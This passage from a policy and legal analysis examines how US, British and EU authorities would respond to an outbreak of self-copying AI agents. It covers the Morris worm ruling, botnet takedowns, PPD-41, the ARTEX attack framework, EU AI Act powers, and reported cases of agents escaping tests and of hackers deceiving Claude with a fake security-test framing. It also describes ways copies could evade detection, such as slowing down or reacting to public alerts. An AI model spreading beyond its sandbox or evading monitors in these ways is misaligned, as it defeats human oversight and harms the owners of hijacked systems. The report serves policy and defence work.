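Programmers at the affected universities did most of the work of repairing the computers, and the police case played no part in it. Within weeks, Carnegie Mellon University set up the Computer Emergency Response Team Coordination Center at the direction of DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. The centre collected reports of security flaws, warned administrators and helped them coordinate in an emergency. It had no power to arrest or charge anyone, and it could work on a flaw without knowing who had exploited it.

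On appeal, Morris argued that the government should have had to prove that he intended to cause harm as well as to gain access. The judges disagreed after comparing the Act with its 1984 version, in which Congress had put "knowingly" before both the access and the damage. In 1986 Congress changed the word to "intentionally" and used it only once, before the access. The amended Act, which applied to Morris, punished anyone who "intentionally accesses" certain computers without authorisation and thereby causes a loss of at least $1,000.

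Morris also argued that he had only exceeded his authorised access, since he was allowed to use computers at Cornell, Harvard and Berkeley. The court disagreed because he had not used the mail and look-up programs for anything like their intended purpose, and the worm had guessed passwords to get into computers where he had no account.

Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) raises the question of why OpenAI does not face charges when the Morris worm was also an experiment that escaped from a lab. The main legal difference is intent. Morris designed his program to enter other people's computers and misjudged only how often it would copy itself. OpenAI says it never intended its agents to enter Hugging Face.

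By the same reasoning, someone who orders agents to copy themselves onto strangers' computers could be guilty even if he loses control and the agents spread far beyond his plans, because he ordered the access. Congress has since rewritten the section, so prosecutors would now have to prove that he intended damage to convict him of the 10-year offence. They could still charge him with recklessly causing damage, or with causing damage and loss. The ruling binds federal courts only in New York, Connecticut and Vermont, although judges elsewhere can follow it.

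The Morris ruling would not settle a case in which someone told agents to earn money and let them choose how, because Morris had chosen every route into a computer himself. An order to get computing power "by any means" might be enough to show intent or wilful blindness, but an order to run an online shop probably would not. The ruling is also of little help when copies are still spreading months later, after rewriting their own instructions.

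### How police take down a botnet

The police can act against a botnet without first convicting anyone. A typical US operation combines search warrants, civil court orders and cooperation with foreign police.

1. Analysts study the malicious software to learn where infected computers get their instructions, and investigators trace the servers and domain names involved.

2. US police get warrants for the control servers in their own country, and foreign police seize those in theirs. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act also lets the government take property used in an offence and the proceeds.

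3. Under 18 U.S.C. 1345, the Justice Department can ask a civil court to stop a continuing fraud. The judge may order whatever is needed to prevent a "continuing and substantial injury". In a 2011 case against the Coreflood botnet, a court let the government replace the control servers with its own and tell the infected computers to stop running the malicious software.

4. If the police need to reach into the victims' computers, they can ask for a remote-search warrant under Rule 41(b)(6)(B) of the Federal Rules of Criminal Procedure. One judge can authorise searches in many parts of the country if the case concerns an offence under subsection (a)(5) and the damaged computers are in five or more of the 94 federal court districts. Before December 2016, investigators would generally have needed a warrant in each district. They must make reasonable efforts to notify the owners.

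In the example outbreak, Rule 41(b)(6)(B) would suit the hijacked servers if enough of them are in the United States. The rented servers are less likely to count as "damaged", but the police could serve ordinary warrants on the hosting companies. They would need help from the local police for servers in the other two countries. Section 1345 should apply too, because the copies pay for their computing through fraud. It would be harder to apply to an outbreak that hijacked machines without defrauding anyone.

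All these powers depend on evidence of an offence, but the police don't have to name the offender first. Evidence of stolen cards and hijacked machines would probably satisfy a judge, even if investigators later concluded that no person had intended the break-ins. Since 2021, Australian police have also been able to get a data disruption warrant, which lets them alter or delete data to frustrate a serious crime, even if they don't plan to prosecute anyone.

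The takedown of Emotet shows how well police action can work and how long its effects may last. Emotet was malware that infected computers through email attachments. Its operators sold access to those computers to other criminals, some of whom installed ransomware. The US Justice Department counted about 1.6 million infected computers worldwide between April 2020 and January 2021, more than 45,000 of them in the United States. In January 2021, police from eight countries took control of Emotet's network of several hundred servers.

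Infected computers regularly checked the servers for a new version of Emotet, so the police then put their own file there. The file cut off the criminals' contact with the computers that downloaded it, and removed Emotet from them that April. It did not remove other malicious software that Emotet had already installed.

Emotet returned in November 2021, about ten months after the takedown, when researchers saw another botnet, TrickBot, installing a new version. By March 2022 the security firm Black Lotus Labs had counted about 130,000 infected machines. The takedown had cleaned up the old network, but at least some of the people behind Emotet were evidently still free and still had the code.

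This operation relied on a central control server and an update that every machine would accept, and an agent outbreak could lack both. Each copy could keep its own model and notes and decide for itself what to do next. Seizing a server would stop only the copies on that server. Arresting the person who launched them might not help either, since he may have no password or command that stops them.

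Suppose the police removed 1,800 of the 2,000 servers in the example outbreak in one day. If the remaining 200 doubled every week, there would be 1,600 after three weeks and 3,200 after four. This growth rate is invented, and copies that each need a whole server would probably spread more slowly. But the example shows why removing most of an outbreak could achieve less than removing most of a botnet, whose surviving machines may be useless without their operator.

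The police have dealt with decentralised networks before. The GameOver Zeus botnet passed instructions between infected computers, and in 2014 investigators redirected those computers to servers under their control. But those investigators could study one communication system that every machine used in the same way, whereas AI agents could change how they communicate or stop communicating altogether.

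The copies in the example outbreak all still have to pay for servers, so banks could block the cards they use and hosting companies could check new customers more carefully. Hosting companies could also search for the altered model's file, although a copy could evade a simple match by changing a few bytes. Michael Bailey expects most machines to depend on a few that hold the model. If he is right, the police would again have central machines to seize.

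### What US officials say they will pursue

In September 2026, FBI Director Kash Patel told a congressional hearing that the bureau should use its resources to "go after the people that created these models that are going rogue" for the purpose of committing a crime. He added that the government could not punish people who created something lawfully if a criminal then changed and spread it. The FBI had not publicly announced any investigation of the AI companies' incidents when the Los Angeles Times article appeared.

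Patel's approach fits part of the example outbreak. The FBI would pursue someone who altered the open-weight model to commit fraud, and would leave the original maker alone. It is less clear what the FBI would do about someone who removed the model's safeguards for fun, or a company whose agents escaped from a careless test.

Attorney General Todd Blanche said the Justice Department had no plans to regulate AI, but "if anyone associated with AI violates criminal law, we'll investigate that". His statement leaves room for a case against a developer, but it doesn't settle whether careless testing violates criminal law. An executive order of 2 June 2026 had already directed the department to prioritise cases in which people use AI to enter or damage computers illegally, but it created no new offence.

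Blanche set up the department's Super Intelligence Task Force in a memorandum of 13 October, which the department made public on 5 November. According to the National Law Review, the task force will organise criminal and civil cases involving AI, sort out overlapping investigations, recommend priorities and write guidance on prosecutions. It is also the department's main contact with the White House's Super Intelligence Force. The memorandum is directed at "misuse" by foreign states, criminal organisations, and people or companies that break the law. Misuse implies that someone is using the AI, which may no longer be true in an outbreak.

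The task force's members come from the FBI and seven other parts of the Justice Department, including the National Security Division, ExecutiveGov reports. Together they could bring both a fraud case and an espionage case over the same outbreak, but none of them is an AI testing body. One co-chair says the department will press companies to keep internal safeguards over how their systems behave, which would address the causes of an outbreak more directly than a search for criminals.

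When the task force asks, prosecutors should notify it at the start of an AI-related investigation and again before they file charges or settle the case. The National Law Review expects this to slow investigations, even though it finds no separate approval requirement. According to ExecutiveGov, the memorandum says the process should not cause delay and lets prosecutors skip it when public safety is in imminent danger or evidence could disappear. An outbreak that was still spreading would probably qualify.

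Michael Zweiback, a former head of the cyber and intellectual property section at the US attorney's office in Los Angeles, takes a tougher line than Patel. He told the Los Angeles Times that the department has statutes it could use against a company that was "reckless in the way that it tests its AI agents". If an agent escaped and did substantial damage, prosecutors would have to decide whether to make an example of the company. Patel was describing where the FBI should put its resources, so both men could be right. The problem for Zweiback's view is that the present Act requires intentional access, and Raj has the stronger argument on that point.

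Two proposals would change the law. Senator Josh Hawley has outlined a bill that would let prosecutors charge a company that knew its agents could commit crimes and failed to create reasonable safeguards, according to MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, urged senators to consider strict liability, which requires no proof of intent, when agents cause death, injury or damage to critical infrastructure, Liu reports. To decide whether safeguards were reasonable under Hawley's bill, the police would also have to examine how the company had trained, tested and monitored the model.

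### The example outbreak as a criminal case

Under current law, the FBI would first try to find out who rented the earliest server and who altered the model, with profit as the obvious motive. It would trace the stolen cards to whoever sold them and compare login addresses, domain registrations and the wording of the copies' scripts with earlier cases.

Tracing the money could also be the best way to tell whether anyone is still in charge. A criminal operator would normally take some of the proceeds, and investigators could follow the payments to an exchange, a bank account or a purchase. If all the money went back into paying for servers for months, that would suggest that nobody was taking a profit. This would not rule out a botnet, since the operator might be waiting to collect or might have died, but it would give detectives a reason to doubt that label without having to understand the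 model.

The same inquiries could let the police preserve and copy the disks, seize servers, freeze accounts, confiscate the proceeds and warn the owners of hijacked machines. If they found whoever launched the agents, they could arrest that person, and prosecutors could seek a prison sentence. These steps might shrink the outbreak considerably, and losing its money could hurt it more than losing some of its servers.

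The FBI would examine the model only as far as it helped the case. Instructions to spread, or training examples about stealing cards, could prove that the person who altered the model had a criminal purpose. If a defendant claimed that the agents had disobeyed him, both sides would have a reason to test how they behaved. But if the police found that the person who launched the agents had plainly ordered the fraud, a court could convict him without anyone learning why the copies kept going after he stopped giving orders, or whether the original model's training made that more likely. The conviction wouldn't stop other people from downloading the same model, or legally require its maker to change the next one.

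## What happens if it is treated as a cyberattack on the nation?

If officials treated an AI agent outbreak as a cyberattack on the United States, no single agency would lead the whole response. A 2016 presidential directive splits the work among the FBI, CISA and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, and all three could start before anyone knew who or what was behind the event. If officials blamed a foreign state, they could also use measures such as sanctions and operations abroad. Most of these measures must target a foreign government, group or person, and an outbreak may not involve one.

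### How the US divides up a major incident

The rules come from Presidential Policy Directive 41, the White House's *United States Cyber Incident Coordination* (2016). It defines a cyber incident as any event on a computer network that endangers computers or the data on them, and its opening lists malfunction, human error and malicious activity as dangers. An incident is "significant" if it is likely, alone or together with related incidents, to do demonstrable harm to national security, foreign relations, the economy, or the public's confidence, liberties, health or safety.

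The example outbreak might not count as significant at first, because a few hosting companies dealing with stolen cards would look like ordinary fraud. Officials would have to notice that the 2,000 servers were part of the same outbreak, or find that some of the hijacked machines belonged to a hospital or a defence supplier. The severity scale that goes with the directive also has a column for the attacker's "intended consequence", which officials would have to guess.

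Three strands of work then run at the same time:

- **Threat response** means pursuing whoever is behind the incident. The FBI leads it, collecting evidence, linking related cases and looking for ways to disrupt the attacker.
- **Asset response** means helping victims protect and restore their systems. The Department of Homeland Security leads it through what is now CISA, which also warns others who may be at risk.
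- **Intelligence support** means bringing together what the agencies know about the threat and finding the gaps. The intelligence director's office leads it.

The directive gives threat response to the FBI because significant incidents often involve "at least the possibility of a nation-state actor". The FBI investigates both spies and criminals, so it wouldn't have to hand the case over if a suspected criminal turned out to be a spy, or the reverse.

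Officials compared a cyber incident to arson in a message that Government Technology reprinted, with asset responders as the firefighters and threat responders as the investigators looking for the arsonist. An outbreak could turn out to be more like an electrical fire, caused by a fault rather than an attacker, and the directive puts nobody in charge of investigating the fault.

A Cyber Unified Coordination Group brings together the three lead agencies and can add other agencies, companies and foreign partners, so CAISSI could take part. The National Security Council's senior committees or the White House's Cyber Response Group can order one, and two of the agencies that usually attend the Cyber Response Group can request one. Agencies must form one when a significant incident hits infrastructure whose failure could be catastrophic. The group cannot command its members, which keep control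 of their own staff and powers.

In the SolarWinds case, the government started defending its networks immediately, but sanctions had to wait until it had identified the attacker. In December 2020, a security company discovered that hackers had hidden malicious code in an update to SolarWinds' network-management software, which about 18,000 customers had installed. CISA ordered civilian agencies to disconnect the software that same day, and the three lead agencies formed a coordination group within the week. In January the group called the hackers "likely Russian in origin". The White House formally blamed Russia's foreign intelligence service only in April, when it also announced sanctions.

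### Does the directive still stand?

The directive still appears to be in force. In December 2025, Nextgov/FCW's *Trump admin to revisit bedrock cyber policies as it implements new strategy* (2025) reported that the administration would re-examine it, along with a classified document on which agencies may launch cyber operations. As of early December 2026, the White House does not seem to have published a replacement.

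Some of the offices the directive names have changed. The Homeland Security centre responsible for asset response became part of CISA, which Congress created in 2018. The directive has the intelligence director's office lead intelligence support through its Cyber Threat Intelligence Integration Center, but in August 2025 the office announced plans to scale it back. The White House's *Annex to the Directive on United States Cyber Incident Coordination* (2016) made the president's cybersecurity coordinator, "or an equivalent successor", chair of the Cyber Response Group. The White House abolished the coordinator's post in 2018, and in 2021 Congress created a National Cyber Director, who advises the president on cybersecurity.

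In late November 2026, a White House official told Townhall that the administration would reorganise cyber policy through the National Security Council and the Homeland Security Council (*How the White House Is Leveling Up Cybersecurity Efforts*, 2026). CISA was dropping its hiring limits to take on 200 "mission-critical" staff and at least 400 others, so it would still have been recruiting if an outbreak had occurred that winter.

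### What the cyber agencies can order

CISA has much stronger powers inside the federal government than outside it. It can order civilian agencies to patch or disconnect a system, but it can't make a hosting company switch off a server, and companies get its help only if they ask. It can also subpoena internet providers for the contact details of people who own vulnerable equipment of the kind used in critical infrastructure, so it can warn them.

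The NSA has fewer networks to defend. Under the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-12* (2026), its director is the National Manager for national-security systems, the networks that handle classified, military and intelligence work. Norris reports in *Trump Signs NSPM-12, Overhauling Cybersecurity Rules for National Security Systems* that the June 2026 memorandum also gives the agency authority to issue emergency directives. If the outbreak never reached those networks, the NSA's main contribution would be the intelligence it could collect abroad.

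Britain gives both jobs to GCHQ. Its National Cyber Security Centre can use secret intelligence about an attack and publish advice that doesn't reveal the source. The Intelligence Services Act 1994 lets GCHQ gather signals intelligence for national security, for economic well-being in relation to people abroad, or to help prevent or detect serious crime. GCHQ could therefore investigate an outbreak as serious crime without first suspecting a foreign state. In a national emergency, ministers lead the response, the centre coordinates government departments, and the National Crime Agency pursues suspects.

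The British arrangement should save time, since the people who see foreign traffic and the people who advise victims work for the same organisation. But outsiders cannot easily check what the agency knows. The centre also lacks a regulator's powers, so it could advise an AI company to change a model but not require it to.

### What cyber defenders look for

On 30 November 2026 CISA issued an alert on "agentic offensive frameworks", programs that connect AI agents to hacking tools and automate stages of an attack. CISA's *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026) reports numerous incidents at federal agencies, state and local governments and critical infrastructure operators. MeriTalk notes that CISA did not say how many.

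These frameworks don't change the techniques that attackers use or the flaws they exploit, in CISA's view. They let attackers try more routes against more organisations, and faster. CISA therefore recommends familiar measures: take systems off the public internet where possible, patch quickly, use login methods that resist phishing, give each account the least access it needs, and divide networks so that an intruder cannot roam. It also tells defenders to watch for three signs:

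- sudden bursts of activity;
- security tools that someone has switched off;
- outgoing traffic that is unusual for that machine.

Organisations should also decide in advance who may cut off a system, and practise saving disks and memory as evidence. In an outbreak, saving that evidence may matter most of these steps, because the copies' notes could show what they were doing.

The FBI had warned about one of the frameworks, ARTEX, on 13 November. The user describes a goal in ordinary language, and ARTEX's agents scan the target, break in and copy data, using whichever AI model the user has connected. According to the FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026), some attackers gained privileged access to a system less than three hours after first targeting it. The developer withdrew the program on 8 October, after reports of abuse, but other people had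 already copied it. By early November, researchers had found more than 1,600 ARTEX control panels exposed on the internet.

The agents also set off plenty of alarms, but the FBI is concerned that defenders have too little time to respond before the agents finish.

CISA's three signs would probably reveal some of the hijacked servers in the example outbreak. Copies are harder to detect on servers they have rented themselves, because they have no security tools to disable and heavy processor use is normal for a paying customer. Copies that slowed down to avoid suspicion might escape notice on both kinds of server.

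Combining reports would help because each victim sees so little. SC Media's opinion article *One report, many missions* argues that a campaign often becomes visible only when CISA combines several victims' information. The law on infrastructure incidents requires other federal agencies to pass the reports they receive to CISA. But the rule that would require companies to report had been awaiting White House approval since 1 October, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits*.

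CISA's new reporting form, announced on 9 November, has questions about whether an incident involved malware, social engineering, hacking techniques or an insider threat. It describes the activity in terms from MITRE ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue of attackers' methods. Anthropic has criticised the catalogue for not yet covering an AI that plans and carries out an attack without human intervention. A victim could therefore fill in the form accurately without reporting the most important fact about an outbreak, that an AI is acting on its own.

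### Are ordinary security controls enough?

Several security experts cited in Johnson's *The AI hacking apocalypse is not inevitable* (2026) think established controls can handle most of the danger from rogue agents. Matt Hartman, a former senior CISA official, says companies can monitor their agents, restrict their permissions and detect abnormal behaviour, though doing so sacrifices some speed and capability. Matt Tait, who used to work at GCHQ, sees "zero chance" that Anthropic's most capable models could copy themselves out and run in the wild, because they need machines that are in effect supercomputers.

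Ciaran Martin, the former head of Britain's cyber centre, criticises Dario Amodei's warning that a swarm of agents could form a botnet and take over the internet within 6 to 12 months. Martin says the warning omits how the agents would break in, persist and evade the police.

Tait is probably right about the largest models. His argument applies less to the example outbreak, which runs on a smaller open-weight model and rents servers in the data centres he has in mind. Most of Hartman's controls are ones a company applies to its own agents, and in an outbreak no company is in charge of the agents. That leaves defence by the victims, which works even against software with no operator. Patching a server, for example, makes it just as hard for an ownerless agent to enter as for one run by a criminal.

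Defenders have trouble responding fast enough. John Harmon of the security company Elastic told MeriTalk that attackers use stolen credentials an average of eight minutes after the first infection. In Help Net Security's *ARTEX, Cairn and friends* (2026), Florian Roth of Nextron Systems points out that an alert can arrive in seconds, but deciding to take a production system offline takes an hour. He recommends removing every service that people don't need.

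Fast patching can also disrupt services. In November 2026, outages hit banks, airlines, federal agencies and technology companies. *White House Replaces Cybersecurity Official After Tech Outages*, a Wall Street Journal article in the Hindustan Times, traces them to patches for flaws that AI had found. Officials said there was no sign of a coordinated cyberattack, according to *Cyber Director Cairncross out as White House resets cyber leadership* (Matishak, 2026).

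A more basic objection is that security controls treat the damage without explaining the behaviour. Closing the hole that a copy used protects one server, but it doesn't show why the copies began to spread, whether the alteration caused it, or whether other people running the same model should worry. In May 2026, CISA (2026), the NSA and their partners in Britain, Australia, Canada and New Zealand did list "emergent behaviors" and "accountability gaps" among the new risks from agents, but their advice was still to manage the risk through limited access, monitoring and oversight.

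The security experts' argument is stronger in the first days, because responders can lock an agent out without understanding it. Understanding it becomes more important if the copies keep finding new ways in, or if thousands of businesses use the model they came from.

Some defensive tools could help with both. Ireland's cyber agency recommends decoy systems because fast-moving agents are likely to enter them by mistake. Amazon's decoys recorded ARTEX agents at work for about a month, according to The Vanguard USA's *FBI Warns ARTEX AI Agents Automate Cyberattacks*. If defenders share records like these, AI researchers could learn how agents choose targets and what they do when an attack fails.

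### What blaming a foreign state adds

The government's March 2026 cyber strategy puts more emphasis on confronting attackers, although the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) notes that disruption is not new. The 2023 strategy already called for "all instruments of national power". Each instrument has its own legal conditions, and the table lists the main ones.

| Measure | Who acts | Legal basis | Main condition |
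|---|---|---|---|
| Classified collection | NSA and other intelligence agencies | Executive Order 12333 | The information must concern foreign governments, organisations or people, or international terrorists |
| Sanctions | Treasury | Executive Order 13694, as amended in 2025 | A foreign person must be responsible for, or complicit in, a significant cyber threat from abroad |
| Military cyber operations | US Cyber Command | Section 1642 of the 2019 defence authorisation act | China, Russia, Iran or North Korea must be conducting an active, systematic and continuing campaign of attacks |
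| Cyber operations with private companies | Justice Department and Homeland Security | Presidential memorandum of August 2026 | The target must be a foreign criminal organisation |
| Export controls | Commerce Department | Export Control Reform Act of 2018 | Someone must be exporting goods, software or technology that the rules cover |

The president can order military operations under authority other than Section 1642, but that section's wording gives officials a reason to look for involvement by one of the four governments it names. Sanctions would achieve little if the outbreak had no sponsor. They work by freezing a person's property and cutting off their business, and the copies of the agent have no legal identity to put on a sanctions list.

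Intelligence agencies have more freedom to act because they can start collecting information while they are still trying to find out whether foreigners are involved. Servers abroad would give them a reason to look. Surveillance inside the United States is harder because a judge who approves it under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act generally needs probable cause that the target is a foreign power or its agent. In that law, an agent is a person or group working for a foreign power.

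The programme for private companies is the newest of these measures. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Expands Capabilities to Combat Transnational Cyber-Enabled Crime* (2026) describes it as a way to disrupt foreign criminals who attack Americans. Vetted companies may damage those criminals' systems or secretly enter them after officials from both departments approve the operation in writing. Mondaq's *License To Hack* adds that a company must stop and notify the Justice Department if it mistakenly hits an American or US infrastructure.

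That condition would be hard to meet in an outbreak whose copies run on innocent people's machines, some of them probably American. The memorandum also assumes that a criminal organisation exists. If whoever launched the copies had gone and they were just running on their own, the departments might have no lawful target for the programme.

### When there was a state, and when there wasn't

In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a group it called GTG-1002 had used its Claude model to try to spy on about 30 organisations, and had succeeded in a few cases. Anthropic concluded with high confidence that the Chinese state sponsored the group. According to Axios' *Future of Cybersecurity*, the hackers deceived Claude by presenting the work as a routine security test. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the work, and that people stepped in at only a few important decisions.

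*The Emergence of Autonomous Cyber Attacks*, a memo from the AI policy institute IAPS, describes the operation as apparently the first publicly known case of AI autonomously carrying out multi-step attacks on well-defended targets. It adds that the operation's impact is unknown. Anthropic later wrote that the number of techniques was unremarkable and that the operation stood out for using an agent to orchestrate them.

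The hostile-state label seems to have been correct in this case, and it explained the agents' spying reasonably well, since they were following spies' instructions. But Anthropic could name the sponsor because it ran the model and could see the accounts and prompts. Nobody would have such records for an open-weight model running on hijacked servers.

The origin of an AI hacking tool such as ARTEX is not a reliable sign of who used it. A Chinese engineer wrote ARTEX, according to The Vanguard USA. The FBI found that attackers mostly connect it to Chinese models because they are cheap, capable and rarely refuse requests. Chinese espionage groups have used it. A gang in South Korea also used it, and police there arrested seven suspects over attacks on more than 90 organisations, according to iAfrica's *FBI Warns AI Hacking Tool ARTEX Is Powering Fast, Automated Cyberattacks Worldwide*. An investigator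 who relied on the origin of the program and the model would have blamed Beijing for the gang's attacks as well as the espionage.

Amazon's decoys also recorded something close to one feature of an outbreak. In the largest campaign, agents stole keys to AI services, and the operation used the stolen keys to pay for the computing that found more keys. Amazon called it "self-sustaining", but the term described how the operation was funded, and people could still have been directing it. Amazon believed with moderate confidence that the ARTEX activity it had recorded came from several groups linked to China.

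### The export controls on Mythos 5

The government can apply export controls to an AI company even if no attack has happened. In June 2026, the administration imposed them on Anthropic's Mythos 5 on national-security grounds, shortly after the model's release. Anthropic had said the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in every major operating system. FedScoop reports that the government lifted the controls after the company worked with officials and others to review its guardrails. Even then, only a government-approved group could use Mythos 5, while a model built on the same technology was available worldwide.

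FedScoop does not name the legal basis. The usual one would be the 2018 Act in the table, which aims to restrict exports that would make a "significant contribution to the military potential of any other country" and so harm US security. The Commerce Department's regulations let it tell a single company that it needs a licence without publishing a rule for everyone, which would suit a case about one model. Applying this to a file of weights sent abroad would be simple. It is less certain whether it could apply to foreign customers using a model over the internet, because the department has generally not treated remote use of software as an export.

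Through the controls, the government gave the developer a reason to review its safeguards before any harm occurred, which a criminal case would not have done. But the controls concerned what an adversary might do with the model, so such a review would not have to cover what the model might do without being instructed.

They would also be almost useless in the example outbreak. The regulations generally exempt software and technology that anyone can freely obtain, which would include an open-weight model. Even a new rule could not recall copies that people had already downloaded.

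### The Super Intelligence Force

President Trump put his intelligence director, Jay Clayton, in charge of national AI policy on 4 October 2026, as head of a new Super Intelligence Force. Clayton, a Wall Street lawyer and former chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission, has no background in technology (Khaleej Times, *Trump names national intelligence chief to lead new White House AI*, 2026). He has argued that the United States must be first in AI because coming second would increase the risks, "particularly from our adversaries".

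The Force has a wider view than its chairman's job suggests, because its other leaders are Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. According to Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI*, the Force reports to the president and his chief of staff. Under its charter, it is to review the risks of AI and the existing ways of reporting breaches, hacks and other incidents, and to recommend how the government could respond better under its existing powers. It has 120 days to do this, so its report is due about 1 February 2027.

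As reported, the charter would have the Force give advice, not command a response. Its recommendations could still affect who hears about an outbreak first. Clayton has made incident reporting a central priority and is considering whether to make it mandatory, MeriTalk reports. He cited Anthropic's agents, which submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to the State Department during tests. The government told the company to help those affected, patch their systems and stop it happening again.

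Clayton also said that an agent's autonomy does not excuse its developer. "If your product does that, you are responsible," he said of AI products that hack websites. This is a statement of policy, and prosecutors would still need to prove the state of mind that the criminal law requires. It is also easier to apply to the visa applications, where everyone knew whose agents they were, than to the example outbreak, where "your product" could mean the original model, the stranger's altered version or the agents that someone built from it.

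On 23 November, *Trump's top intelligence official is also taking charge of cyber policy* (Isenstadt and Curi, 2026) reported that Clayton would also be acting national cyber director. He replaces Sean Cairncross until the Senate confirms Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer. An official told MeriTalk that Clayton has worked with the NSA, the Treasury and several White House offices in leading the Force (*Clayton Tapped as Acting National Cyber Director as Davies Awaits Senate Confirmation*). The official's list does not include CISA or CAISSI.

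While this lasts, the same man oversees intelligence support under Directive 41, advises the president on cybersecurity and leads the work on AI policy. That could make it easier to involve AI specialists early in the response to an outbreak. But the official best placed to involve them also runs the intelligence agencies, whose daily work focuses on foreign threats.

The FBI announced a six-step programme called Countershift on 1 December. Kash Patel said one aim was to get reports of possible intrusions to people who can respond immediately (Zurier, 2026, *US agencies issue guidance on agentic offensive frameworks*).

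### The example outbreak as an attack on the nation

Suppose CISA receives reports from several hosting companies and notices the same altered model in all of them. Directive 41 requires the first agency that learns of an incident to notify the others rapidly, so the FBI and the intelligence director's office could be involved within hours. CISA could send every large hosting company a description of the files and how the copies behave. The FBI would preserve disks and trace payments, as it would in any fraud case.

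The national-security label would improve the government's reach most. A police request for evidence from another country can take months, but cyber agencies in allied countries already exchange warnings with CISA and the NSA. The NSA might also see traffic between the foreign servers that victims could not. If the copies communicated with each other, monitoring that traffic could be the quickest way to count them.

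Secrecy would also have some value, because agents that can search the web could read a public alert on how to find them and then act differently. Without an alert, officials could watch quietly and remove many copies on the same day. But the hosting companies, and the researchers who might recognise the model's behaviour, would get less information, and later.

Given GTG-1002, it would be reasonable to look for a state sponsor at first, but the search could be hard to end. If analysts find no orders from outside, that may be because nobody is giving any, or because a skilled intelligence service is hiding them. Officials can easily take the lack of evidence as proof of skill. It would help if they decided early what they would expect to see from a state: stolen secrets going to someone, targets that match a government's interests, or new instructions arriving after a setback. Copies that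 steal money and spend all of it on servers wouldn't fit this pattern well.

Officials have suspected the wrong country of a cyberattack before. In February 1998, while the United States was preparing for possible air strikes on Iraq, intruders broke into a series of US military computers, partly through an internet provider in the United Arab Emirates. Some officials suspected Iraq, but within weeks investigators traced the attacks to two teenagers in California and a young Israeli who was advising them.

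Those investigators did find the people responsible. In an outbreak they might not, and a wrong accusation could hinder the clean-up. Only the police in each of the three countries with infected servers could seize the machines there and hand over the logs. If Washington accused one of those governments of launching the attack, its police would be less likely to help.

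## What happens if it is treated as an AI failure?

AI regulators and AI safety institutes would start by trying to find out why the agents began to spread. The police and the cyber-defence agencies could do most of their work without knowing this. A regulator can compel a company to hand over records and sometimes to withdraw a model, while an institute can only test models and give advice. Both work best when they can deal with a known company. In the example outbreak there may be no such company, because a stranger altered the agents' open-weight model.

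### What the EU can demand

The European Commission has the broadest powers over AI models, which it exercises through its AI Office. The office directly supervises the makers of general-purpose models, while national authorities supervise most other AI products, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). The makers' duties began in 2025, but the Commission has been able to investigate and fine them only since 2 August 2026.

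The Act calls the company that puts a model on the market its "provider", even if the model is free. A case against a provider could go through three stages:

1. The Commission requests documents and any other information it needs to check that the provider is obeying the Act. Under the European Commission's text of *Article 91*, the request must set a deadline, and the provider must answer.

2. If the answers are insufficient, or a model may pose a systemic risk, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts. The European Commission's text of *Article 92* lets the Commission request access to the model, including its source code. The office must first consult a board of member-state representatives.

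3. The Commission can ask the provider to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model, under the European Commission's text of *Article 93*. If the provider offers its own plan for reducing a systemic risk, the Commission can make that plan binding.

Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains that a provider risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover if it ignores a request, gives misleading answers or obstructs an evaluation. The higher figure applies, so a company with a turnover of €20 billion could owe €600 million.

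In an outbreak, the second stage could delay the third. The Commission can demand measures against a systemic risk only if an evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern". Article 93 doesn't set this condition for a withdrawal, but the Commission would still have to show that the withdrawal was necessary and appropriate.

The Commission sent its first formal requests in late August. According to a Euronews report summarised in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), the AI Office sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic after finding that the documents they had volunteered about their agents' break-ins were insufficient. The Commission itself has not named the recipients. Its questions to the makers of the most advanced models include whether those models run in environments they cannot break out of, and weak containment is one possible cause of an outbreak.

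Since July 2026 the AI Office has also been able to inspect companies. Under *Article 75a* (artificialintelligenceact.eu), its officials can enter a company's business premises in the EU, copy records, question staff, seal rooms and order the company to keep data. If the company obstructs them, the national authority can call in the police. These powers cover AI systems, meaning products built on a model, but not models themselves. They apply mainly when the same company made both the model and the product.

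The office employs around 125 people, which Brando Benifei, the European Parliament's lead negotiator on the Act, says is nowhere near enough (The New Indian Express, *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?*). *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the unit that evaluates models had 36 staff just before the new powers began. The EU also waited months to test Anthropic's Mythos because of US export controls, and an EU official admitted that this could happen again.

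### Does the AI Act cover a model that is still in testing?

Most of the known incidents of 2026 happened during tests, and lawyers disagree about whether the Act applies to them. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, though not testing in real-world conditions. According to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), the cases against OpenAI and Anthropic raise the question of whether the Act covers models that escape a test.

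According to *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026), the Commission says providers must manage systemic risks from the start of a model's main training run until its retirement. A spokesman added that the Commission can enforce the law during testing if a loss of control affects the EU's internal market. Benifei and three other members of the European Parliament disagree, saying the current rules leave out the development phase. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher in Brussels, told Soares there is no clear consensus because the Act is product legislation built around putting things on the market.

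The AI Act's wording favours those who doubt the Commission's authority when a company never releases the model. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that, even after the July amendments, the Act applies to providers "placing on the market" general-purpose models in the EU. The Commission has a better case if the model is already on the market and the company is testing it further.

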